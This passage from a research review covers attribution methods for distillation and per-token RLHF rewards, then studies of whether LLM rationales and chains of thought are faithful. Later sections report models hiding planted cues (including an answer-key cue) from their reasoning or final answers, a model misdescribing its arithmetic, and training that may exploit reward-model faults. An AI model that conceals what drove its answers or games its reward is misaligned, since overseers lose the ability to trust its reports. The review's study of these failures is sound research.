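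The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks for a student with 1.5 billion parameters, itself distilled from DeepSeek R1. The first column uses one answer per question, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. The second averages over 6 or 32 randomly sampled answers.

| What the student learns from | One answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 44.8 | 50.9 |
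| Selected segments, the rest deleted | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| Selected segments, the rest left out of the loss | 46.9 | 51.7 |
| Random segments, the rest left out of the loss | 45.1 | 50.8 |
| Segments with the highest entropy | 44.5 | 51.2 |
| Single tokens with the largest attributions | 46.1 | 50.8 |

Wang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 4.7 percent, which is the relative gain from 44.8 to 46.9. The first column is less reliable than the results from sampled answers, because two very small benchmarks count as much as the others. On one, the student got 12 of 30 problems right instead of 8, and on the other 24 of 40 instead of 28. With sampled answers, the gain is 0.8 points over full traces and 0.9 over random segments. For a 7-billion-parameter student, also distilled from R1, the gain is only 0.3 points.

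Of the students in this group of experiments, these are the most similar to current reasoning models. Using attribution to choose which parts of a trace to train them on works slightly better than choosing at random, and the rejected parts still have to stay in the text. This is a much weaker result than replacing a rationale with 15 of its words.

Choosing tokens by entropy takes less computation because it needs no gradients. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and is high where many continuations are plausible. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) guides a student only on high-entropy tokens near the start of a response, on the theory that the opening sets the direction and the student can word the rest itself. *Finding the Evidence* (2026) argues that entropy picks out connecting words and points where the reasoning branches, but misses intermediate steps where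 the student is confident and wrong. The teacher most needs to correct those steps. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the segments that mattered most to the answer had lower entropy than the others.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a more direct test. It replaces a token with an alternative and counts the original as critical only if the answer becomes wrong. Changing "calculate" to "determine" leaves the answer correct, so the student doesn't have to learn that word. In the paper's example, changing "consider" to "break" leads to a wrong answer.

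## Rewards: scores per token against written critiques

In distillation, the student has a target for every token it writes. Reinforcement learning usually provides much less guidance, because the model receives a single number for a whole response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses they preferred, and the language model then trains to raise its scores. If a summary has four good sentences and a false one, its score doesn't show which one is false. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

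For a response y of T tokens to a prompt x, the reward at token t is

$$R_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r(x, y)$$

Here π_θ gives the probabilities of the model in training, and π_ref gives those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The first part penalizes the model at every token for drifting from its starting point, but it contains no information about quality. The second part, the reward model's score r, is added only at the last token.

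The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). At each token, PPO predicts how much reward is still to come, and it reinforces tokens after which the outcome is better than predicted. A prediction error k tokens later is weighted by λ^k, where λ is a number below 1. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, an error 99 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6 percent. When the whole score arrives at the end of a long response, it therefore affects how early tokens are reinforced mainly through PPO's predictions, which are poor at the start of training.

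Feature attribution can divide the score among a response's tokens without further annotation. The reward model is a network that takes a response and produces a number, so an attribution method can estimate how much each token contributed to that number.

### Dividing the score by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's attention weights to divide its score among the response tokens. The method takes the last layer's attention from the position where the model predicts the score, averages it over all heads, and rescales it so that the response tokens' shares sum to 1. If a response scores 8 and a token has 5 percent of the attention, the token receives 0.4. The reward model has already computed these weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

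Chan and colleagues compared this with the ordinary single reward and with equal shares for every token. Equal shares are a useful control because they spread the reward across tokens without adding information about which ones matter. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Task and model | Single reward | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
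| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| One-turn dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion) | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention made a clear difference only on film reviews, where equal shares did worse than the single reward. In dialogue, equal shares provided 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward out. On summaries, the intervals overlap. An automatic judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention shares 69 percent of the time over the one trained with a single reward, but Chan and colleagues don't report the same comparison with equal shares.

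Spreading the reward across tokens helped more as responses got longer. When the film reviews had to be 140 to 160 tokens long, models trained with a single reward often learned to write good reviews and then collapsed. Models trained with any kind of per-token reward stayed stable, including those that gave every token an equal share. Chan and colleagues didn't search widely for better training settings, so the single reward might also have worked with different settings.

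Another control used attention weights from the language model that wrote the review instead of from the reward model. This did slightly better than equal shares but no better than the single reward, which suggests that the useful information was specific to the reward model.

Attention shares can't be negative, so if a response has a high overall score, even its worst phrase gets a positive reward. Chan and colleagues suggest that DeepLift, which can give negative scores, might be more informative, though it would need much more computation.

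### Shapley values over segments

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the score among the parts of a response using Shapley values, which average each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a response consists of segment A followed by segment B, and the reward model gives 0.5 to A alone, 0.3 to B alone, 0.6 to both together and 0 to an empty response.

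- A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after B (0.3 to 0.6), so its share is 0.4.
- B adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after A (0.5 to 0.6), so its share is 0.2.

The shares sum to the full score of 0.6. The model receives 0.4 when it completes A and 0.2 when it completes B, instead of 0.6 at the end.

Cao and colleagues score A alone by replacing B with blank space and leaving A where it was. Their example is a film review that calls some scenes disturbing to sit through but ends by praising a powerful and moving story. The review's total reward is about 10. The attention method assigns much of this to the final full stop. The Shapley method assigns +4.0 to "moving", +2.2 to "powerful", and negative rewards to the phrase about disturbing scenes.

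Exact Shapley values soon take too much computation as the number of segments grows, so the method uses single tokens as segments only for short responses. For longer ones, it uses grammatical phrases or whole sentences. It also calculates Owen values, a variant that treats neighbouring segments as blocks when it combines them with segments elsewhere. For N segments, this reduces the number of scores needed from 2^N to roughly N², or from about a million to hundreds when N is 20.

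The table shows the average reward on test prompts after training. The figures come from *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis proposal by one of SCAR's authors.

| Task and model | Single reward | Equal shares | Attention shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, Pythia (1 billion parameters) | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
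| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion) | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

Shapley shares did best on all three tasks. In dialogue, however, equal shares and attention shares did worse than the single reward, whereas Chan and colleagues found that both did better with the same kind of language model and reward model. This is possibly because Chan and colleagues averaged the reward over the whole of training, which favours methods that learn quickly, while SCAR's figures are for the finished models. The published spread across five runs in dialogue is suspiciously small, at 0.00 or 0.01 for every method. Reinforcement learning results normally vary more than that, so the spread may not capture the variation between separate training runs.

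SCAR's advantage was smaller under automatic judges, which didn't use the reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those of the single-reward model 61.2 percent of the time, and to those of the attention model 60.3 percent. In dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's responses to those of the same two models 56.3 and 54.9 percent of the time, respectively. Each figure comes from about 1,000 comparisons, so chance differences between responses are unlikely to explain the results. However, the comparisons don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Cao and colleagues also don't report an automatic-judge comparison between SCAR and equal shares.

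On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when each segment was a token and 7 when each was a phrase, but the two versions earned similar rewards. The token version earned less reward per GPU hour than the attention method, while the phrase version earned more per GPU hour than any other method. These comparisons used one run per method.

### SHAP and LIME scores with learned weights

In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025), Koo, Yang and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to score every token. Since both methods are noisy, they also tried to learn how much weight to give each one. They trained the language model briefly with one set of weights, measured its reward on held-out prompts, and used Bayesian optimization to choose the next set based on the results so far. They ran 25 trials, each with 80 training samples.

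Before combining the scores, Koo and colleagues apply a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to 1. This discards the negative credit that SHAP and LIME can assign. For example, two tokens with scores of +1 and −1 receive 88 and 12 percent of the reward. The softmax also makes the shares nearly equal when the scores are close to zero, so scores of +0.1 and −0.1 become 55 and 45 percent.

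The table covers two dialogue datasets. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's responses to those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Source of the shares | HH-RLHF: reward | HH-RLHF: win rate | Ultrafeedback: reward | Ultrafeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
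| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP, learned weight | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% |
| LIME, learned weight | 6.26 | 57.6% | 4.37 | 56.7% |
| SHAP and LIME, learned weights | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, learned weights | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

The combination of SHAP and LIME did well on both datasets, but adding attention lowered all four figures, and on HH-RLHF the reward fell below that of the single-reward model. A successful search could have avoided this by giving attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that 25 trials were probably too few for so many weights. If the search can miss the best weights by this much, the other learned results may also be partly due to luck. On MT-Bench, a separate test of conversation, SHAP with a fixed weight scored highest,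 at 7.81 against 7.17 for the single reward.

The experiment had no control that split the reward equally among tokens. That control was especially important because the softmax can make the shares nearly equal, and in Chan and colleagues' experiment equal shares alone produced most of the gain on dialogue.

Koo and colleagues estimate that explaining a response of k tokens takes at most k² times as much computation as scoring it once, or 10,000 times as much for 100 tokens. The search for weights adds at most one more pass over the training data. Attention shares require neither of these computations, and they had a higher win rate on Ultrafeedback than SHAP or LIME used alone.

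### When the best policy stays the same

Changing the rewards can change the behavior a model learns, so all three groups try to prove that dividing the score leaves the best policy unchanged. A policy is the model's rule for choosing each token. In the example with segments A and B, the response earns 0.6 whether the reward arrives as 0.6 at the end or as 0.4 and then 0.2. If dividing the score preserves the total for every response, every policy has the same expected total as before, so the best policy is still the best. The drift penalty doesn't affect this argument because it doesn't change either.

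Cao and colleagues' proof depends on these equal totals. Chan and colleagues instead use an older theorem about "potential-based" rewards, which allows extra rewards equal to the change in some function of the text so far. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because their function includes the score of the finished response, which the text so far doesn't determine. The argument from equal totals still covers their method if the shares replace part of the original reward. Adding the shares to the original reward would double the total and relatively weaken the drift penalty.

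The totals must be exactly equal for every response, and the learner must not discount later rewards. Suppose the learner values a reward at the second segment at 90 percent of the same reward at the first. A response with a total of 0.60, split into 0.2 and 0.4, is then worth 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56. One with a total of 0.59, split into 0.5 and 0.09, is worth 0.581. The learner would prefer the worse response because more of its reward comes early. Cao and colleagues avoid this by not discounting.

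Using PPO raises a further problem that the proofs don't cover. PPO judges each choice only by the rewards that come after it. This is normally safe because a later choice can't affect a reward already received. Shapley shares break this assumption because a token's share depends on the tokens that follow it.

Suppose the model has written A and can continue with B or with another segment, C. The reward model gives 0 to C alone and 0.65 to A followed by C, so C is the better continuation. A's share is now 0.575 and C's is 0.075. PPO compares 0.2 for B with 0.075 for C, so it pushes the model towards B. C also made A more valuable, but that part of the reward is credited to A and doesn't count towards choosing C.

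Leaving some of the reward at the end reduces the problem. In two of SCAR's three tasks, the model received 80 percent of the reward through the shares and 20 percent at the end. In the example, this split gives B 0.28 and C 0.19, so B would still win. SCAR's good results suggest that quicker learning outweighed any errors of this kind on its tasks. But the proof that the best policy is unchanged doesn't guarantee that PPO will find that policy.

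### Segments have an order

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) object in *ShapE-GRPO* that Shapley values suit unordered sets, while a token's contribution depends on its place in the text. B's share of 0.2 is an average that includes the case where B comes before A, although the model always writes A first. SCAR partly answers this objection because it never reorders the text. To score B without A, the reward model receives B in its usual place, after a gap. But that score still affects how much reward each segment gets.

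One could instead reward each segment with the change in score when the model adds it. A would get 0.5, B 0.1 and C 0.15. The shares still sum to the full score, A's share no longer depends on the text after it, and PPO now correctly prefers C. These rewards are also potential-based, so the older theorem applies.

The drawback is that the reward model has to score unfinished responses, which it was not trained on. Zhang criticises earlier methods for this and presents SCAR as the solution, but SCAR relies on scoring responses with blanks in them, which are probably just as unfamiliar to the reward model.

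Ai and colleagues avoid the problem by giving credit to items whose order doesn't matter. Their model writes a list of suggestions, and the reward is the user's highest rating. If the user rates three films 5, 4 and 3, their Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which sum to 5. Ai and colleagues multiply these values by the number of suggestions to keep the rewards at their usual size. Because only the highest rating counts, a short formula gives the exact values.

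They compared this with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average, giving every token in a response the same credit. With Qwen3-8B, the average rating of recommended films rose from 3.71 to 4.14 when the model had the user's viewing history and from 3.63 to 3.82 when it didn't. The share of programming questions with at least one working solution rose from 46.5 to 51.0 percent, and summaries improved slightly. Rewarding only the best suggestion did worse than ordinary GRPO on all four tests, so more specific credit doesn't always help. None of these experiments tested Shapley values for tokens, so they don't show how much the ordering problem harms SCAR.

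### An exact division of a wrong score

All token scores taken from a reward model explain that model's judgement, including its mistakes. The reward model that SCAR used for summaries disagreed with people on about 26 percent of validation pairs. If it overrates confident wording, a faithful attribution will credit the confident words, and training will encourage the language model to use more of them. A more faithful attribution would only identify those words more precisely, without correcting the reward model's error.

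Koo and colleagues found that a higher reward did not always mean better responses. On HH-RLHF, training with a single reward raised the model's score from 5.40 to 5.94, but the judge preferred its responses to the original model's only 48.7 percent of the time. They suspect that the model had overfitted to the reward model, which was trained to judge helpfulness. On the test questions about helpfulness, its win rate was 56 percent, with a margin of 4 points. SHAP and LIME with fixed weights earned slightly lower rewards than the single reward but had higher win rates, so they may have reduced the overfitting on this dataset. On Ultrafeedback, SHAP earned a higher reward than the single reward but had a lower win rate.

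Chan and colleagues warn that any method that is better at optimizing the reward could also be better at exploiting the reward model's faults. They saw no sign of this but didn't investigate it fully. Cao and colleagues argue that SCAR's gains are genuine because its models earned more reward for the same amount of drift from the original model. That rules out large drift as the explanation, but SCAR could still be exploiting faults in the reward model, since that model assigns the rewards.

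The methods also need a reward model that can judge partial text, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Reasoning models often train on mathematics problems with a program that checks only the final answer. If the program gives a reward of 1 whenever the correct answer line is present, with or without the steps before it, the answer line has a Shapley value of 1 and every reasoning step has a value of 0. These values describe the checker accurately but don't show which steps were useful.

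### Turning critiques into rewards

A written critique can also identify which part of a response earned or lost its reward. *Text2Grad* (2025) converts critiques into rewards for spans of text, then uses those rewards to update the model token by token. On summarization, programming and question answering, it reports better results and greater sample efficiency than both PPO with a single reward and methods that put feedback in the prompt. The gains held for a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

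Suppose a summary says that a meeting is on Tuesday, but the original post says Thursday. A critic might correct the day and praise the rest of the summary. A program could then give "Tuesday" a negative reward and the praised phrases positive ones. These rewards look like an attribution, but they come from the critic's judgement of the text, not from a measurement of the reward model. The critic may be better at finding the real mistake because it can compare the summary with the post. But it may also flag a harmless phrase, and no calculation on a reward model would reveal that error.

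Span rewards from a critique don't have to add up to a fixed total either, so the argument from equal totals doesn't guarantee that they preserve the original goal. If each praised phrase got one point, a long response with five such phrases would score higher than a short one with two, even if a reader preferred the short one. Rescaling the rewards could prevent this, but it would require a trustworthy score for the whole response.

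Converting the critique into a negative reward also loses its most useful word, "Thursday". The reward makes "Tuesday" less likely but doesn't identify "Thursday" as the correct replacement. The model has to produce "Thursday" by chance before it can be rewarded for it, which takes 100 attempts on average if it does so 1 percent of the time. Stacey and colleagues' conversion of written explanations into attention targets had a similar effect, keeping the important words but dropping the relation between them.

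A revised response can preserve this information. If the critic, or the model after reading the critique, changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday", training can lower the probability of "Tuesday" and raise that of "Thursday". Koo and colleagues describe a group of existing methods that compare an original response with a revised one and derive token rewards from the differences. These methods convey both where the problem is and what to write instead. They also carry more risk, because a critic that wrongly suggests "Friday" teaches the model a specific falsehood.

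The published results don't show whether attributions or critiques work better. SCAR and *Text2Grad* both report beating PPO with a single reward on summarization, but SCAR's other baselines divide the same reward model's score in different ways, and none of them uses a critique. Comparing the sizes of the two gains wouldn't show this either, because a critic that is more accurate than the reward model could produce a larger gain for that reason alone. A direct test would have to base both signals on the same judge, for instance by having the critic also score the whole response and dividing that score among the tokens.

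## How faithful attributions and rationales are to the model

Two studies tested whether attributions are more faithful than a model's own explanations, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both compared the words that attribution methods select with the words the same models name when asked. One would expect attributions to be more faithful because they are calculated from the model, whereas a model asked to explain itself can write anything that sounds reasonable.

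### Words a model names and words an attribution finds

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, asked models to list the input words that mattered most for a label. For each example, they requested as many words as people had highlighted, and selected the same number with each of three attribution methods. To measure faithfulness, they masked the chosen words and counted how often the model's label changed. The datasets were e-SNLI, FEVER (whether a piece of evidence supports a claim) and MedicalBios (which medical job a person has).

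The test didn't work at first on e-SNLI because the models performed near chance on its three labels. Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B were right 31 to 38 percent of the time, and both Llama models answered "entailment" for more than 80 percent of the examples. Masking every word of the input changed none of Mistral's or Llama-2's answers, so no choice of words could have looked faithful for those two models. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on the labels and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI examples for which masking changed the predicted label after fine-tuning.

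| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Highest attention | 43.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Largest gradients | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Gradient times input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| All | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

The two gradient methods did much better than the lists of words the models named themselves. On FEVER and MedicalBios, the best attribution method also beat these lists for all three models, though for both Llama models the difference on MedicalBios was only three biographies. Human highlights did at least as well as the best attribution method in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, although the people who marked them knew nothing about the models.

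Attributions also moved closer to the human highlights as the models improved. On e-SNLI, fine-tuning raised the overlap between Llama-3's gradient-times-input words and the human highlights from an F1 score of 44.6 to 49.2. The overlap for the words the model itself named fell from 43.1 to 30.0, not far above the 26.5 for random words. On MedicalBios, however, the words that Llama-3 named were more plausible than the attributions, matching the human highlights better (59.8 against 46.7), but they were not more faithful, since masking them changed slightly fewer labels.

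In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) found that the words models named to explain their own answers were the more faithful. They tested Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral, without fine-tuning, on film reviews and long news articles that might contain evidence of forced labour. They masked tokens a few at a time and tracked the model's probability for the correct answer minus its probability for the alternative, rather than counting changed labels. This difference fell fastest when they masked words that the model had named.

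The two attribution methods tested were gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Both often gave their highest scores to tokens with little meaning, such as the marker that opens every prompt. In the news articles, they tended to pick out publishers' names, dates and web addresses.

### Why the two studies disagree

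Part of the disagreement comes from how Brandl and Eberle ordered the words. The list of words a model names has no ranking, so they searched it for the words whose removal lowered the probability difference most and masked those first. In effect, they ran a removal-based attribution method on the model's words and then scored the result with a removal test. They kept the attributions in their original order. When they masked the model's words in random order, the effect was much weaker.

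The comparison with human highlights is fairer than the one with attributions, because the human highlights went through the same search. The words the model named were at least as faithful overall as the human highlights, particularly among the first 10 percent of tokens masked. This is good evidence that a model's list contains words that influence its answer, but weak evidence that the list is more faithful than an attribution, since nobody ran the search on the attributions' top words.

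Fayyaz and colleagues' method probably had the opposite bias. Mistral and Llama-3 named words that mattered less than random ones. A lack of self-knowledge alone can't easily explain this, because a model that guessed should do about as well as chance. But the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, and because the procedure capped the number of masked words, such lists would leave more of the text intact than a random selection. Fine-tuning on labels may also have weakened the models' ability to explain themselves, as Llama-3's falling agreement with people suggests.

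MedicalBios allows a comparison without fine-tuning, because the original models already got 83 to 90 percent of the biographies right. Even within this one study, the better source depended on the model. Masking the words the model itself named changed 36.9 percent of Llama-3's answers, compared with 28.8 percent for the best attribution method. Attribution did better for Mistral (30.3 percent, compared with 19.3) and Llama-2 (37.4 percent, compared with 20.6).

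The result also depends on which parts of the prompt the method can choose from. Suppose an attribution gives 0.5 to the opening marker, 0.2 to the word "review" in the instructions and 0.15 to "dull" in the review (the numbers are invented). A method that picks one token from the whole prompt picks the marker, but if it can choose only from the review, it picks "dull". Brandl and Eberle's attributions covered the whole prompt. A high score for the marker may be correct, because the network may need that token to process everything else, but it doesn't show which evidence the model used.

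The two studies also tested different examples. Brandl and Eberle asked for explanations only when the model had answered correctly, while Fayyaz and colleagues kept every example. A model that names the words a person would name is likely to look faithful when it is right, because those words probably did lead to the answer. Wrong answers are a harder test of faithfulness, and they are also the cases where someone would most want to know why the model answered as it did.

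### What removal tests leave open

Masking creates unnatural texts, which can distort the results. When Fayyaz and colleagues tested the original Mistral on FEVER, masking random words changed 12.2 percent of the answers, but masking all the words changed only 1.7 percent. The model probably gave its default answer when the text was blank, while a partly masked text was unusual enough to disrupt its predictions. Brandl and Eberle saw something similar in the long news articles, where the model's preference for the correct answer dropped and then partly recovered as they masked more.

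A faithful explanation can also fail the test if the text contains several good clues. Fine-tuning Mistral on MedicalBios reduced the effect of masking human-marked words from 44.0 to 14.2 percent. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the tuned model had learned to use more clues and could still answer from those that remained. If "surgical" and "surgeon" are each enough to identify the job, removing either one doesn't change the answer, even though the model uses both.

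*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) notes that there are no ground-truth explanations to check the tests against, which makes these problems harder to manage. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run isn't definitive evidence of faithfulness.

Both studies concern lists of words, so their results may not hold for reasons written in sentences. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested three kinds of self-explanation that can be checked by editing the input and found that faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset. They see no reason to trust free-form explanations, which can't be checked this way, more than the kinds they tested. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that low accuracy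 caused some of the variation, but even if it did, free-form explanations would be just as hard to check.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can test a rationale without ground truth by introducing a cause themselves and checking whether the rationale mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard design in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and justified whatever answer the model gave.

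Anthropic's 2025 study applied the idea to reasoning models by adding a hint about the answer to each question. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent, according to Barez and colleagues.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue, then again with each of six cues pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option. One cue attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and a third to unauthorized access to the answer key. A cue counted as influencing the model if the answer changed to the suggested option. This happened 10,276 times with the five cues that used text, and other models then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue.

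The table shows the percentage of acknowledgements for six of the models under two ways of judging.

| Model | One judge, all cases | Keyword search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 |
| All 12 models | 69.7 | 82.6 |

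The judges had to decide whether the chain depended on the cue, while the keyword search accepted any mention of it. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9 percent by the judges' method and 97.3 percent by the keyword search. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the judges' method and first by the keyword search. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes between chains that rely on the cue openly, mention it but claim to disregard it, or leave it out. If the cue changed the answer, a claim to have disregarded it is false, yet a keyword search counts it as an acknowledgement.

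Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. He attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Acknowledgement rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same cue wording and the same judge.

The cue about an earlier conversation had the lowest acknowledgment rate, 35.5 percent, perhaps partly because some answers changed by chance. Young ran each question only once without a cue, so we can't tell how often answers change on their own. With this cue, answers switched to the suggested option in 650 of about 6,000 runs. If 3 percent of runs would have switched anyway, the cue didn't cause about 180 of those 650 changes, and the model had no influence to acknowledge in them. The same problem would barely affect the rate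 for the answer-key cue, where 3,232 answers changed.

In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its traces and never in its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but it may also be brevity, since a final answer is usually a short summary. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the cue.

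### Left out or made up

A rationale that omits a cause may still be accurate about the causes it mentions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-cue tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. When a cue changed the answer, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought did not mention it. They then gave these chains two other tests.

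In the first test, researchers replaced the chain of reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20 percent of the chains in many settings, and for 60 percent in one. In the second, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and counted the chain as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way passed.

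These tests show that the text of a chain can affect the answer, but a reader needs more than that from an explanation. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to recall only the facts that support the professor's choice, and the model then reasons correctly from those facts. Replacing the chain would change the answer, so the chain passes the first test, but it doesn't reveal why the model considered only those facts. Zaman and Srivastava found that cues can influence an answer through a chain that never mentions them. By Barez and colleagues' standard, such a chain is unfaithful because a faithful explanation must include every cause that was critical to the answer.

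Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90 percent for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16. They take the rise as a sign that single chains omit the cue for lack of space, but the chance of at least one mention always rises with more chains. If every chain had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the cue, 16 chains would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 percent. A user normally sees only one chain. For the other two types of cue, extra samples made little difference, so a lack of space can't explain those omissions.

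Some explanations are wrong as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined internal features that perform addition with others that work like a lookup table, for example for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it had found the sum, the model omitted the lookup and described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, but it is not the procedure the model used.

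### Predicting the model from its explanations

Planted cues test a model's honesty about a single, unusual influence. They also become less informative as models learn to resist such cues, because only changed answers count. Mayne, Kang and colleagues make this objection in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and instead test whether explanations help to predict answers to ordinary questions. They used records from seven datasets, such as patients who may have heart disease. A predictor model sees one record and the answer of the model being explained, then predicts its answer for a real record that differs in at most two features. It does this with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

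$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For Qwen 3 0.6B, the explanations removed 3.8 of a possible 34.3 points of error, a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 11 percent. This was the lowest of the 18 models, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The highest was about 37 percent. Even a perfect explanation would score below 100 percent, because a model that sometimes changes its answer can't be fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues put the upper limit at 77.8 percent, and the explanations reached 35.6 percent.

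A predictor could benefit from any sensible explanation, whether or not it describes the model. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points from 30 to 36. So about nine tenths of the benefit didn't require the model's own explanation, much as chains of thought borrowed from other models kept most of their value in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Mayne and colleagues stress the remaining tenth, which they attribute to models' knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent enough to take seriously, but most of what the predictors learned was about the task.

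Explanations can also mislead, even if they help on average. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, contrary to that principle. The sex of the pedestrians, which it hadn't mentioned, evidently made the difference. In income prediction, however, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed but no more common when sex or race did, so such explanations did not generally hide bias.

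Explanations help people predict a model's answers much less than they help predictor models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. With the model's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. The participants' notes show how an explanation could mislead them. One person first guessed correctly, but then read that carrying mail is less dangerous than some other jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

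The models that acted as judges appeared to gain far more, about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But the judges could apparently decline to guess, and refusals seem to have counted as errors. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5 percent on one set of questions, which is below chance for yes/no questions, so part of its gain may come from answering more often. The human participants always had to guess, and the judge agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time, so its results are a poor substitute for theirs. Hong and Roth claim that the explanations can be useful, but not that they are faithful.

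### Training models to report measured effects
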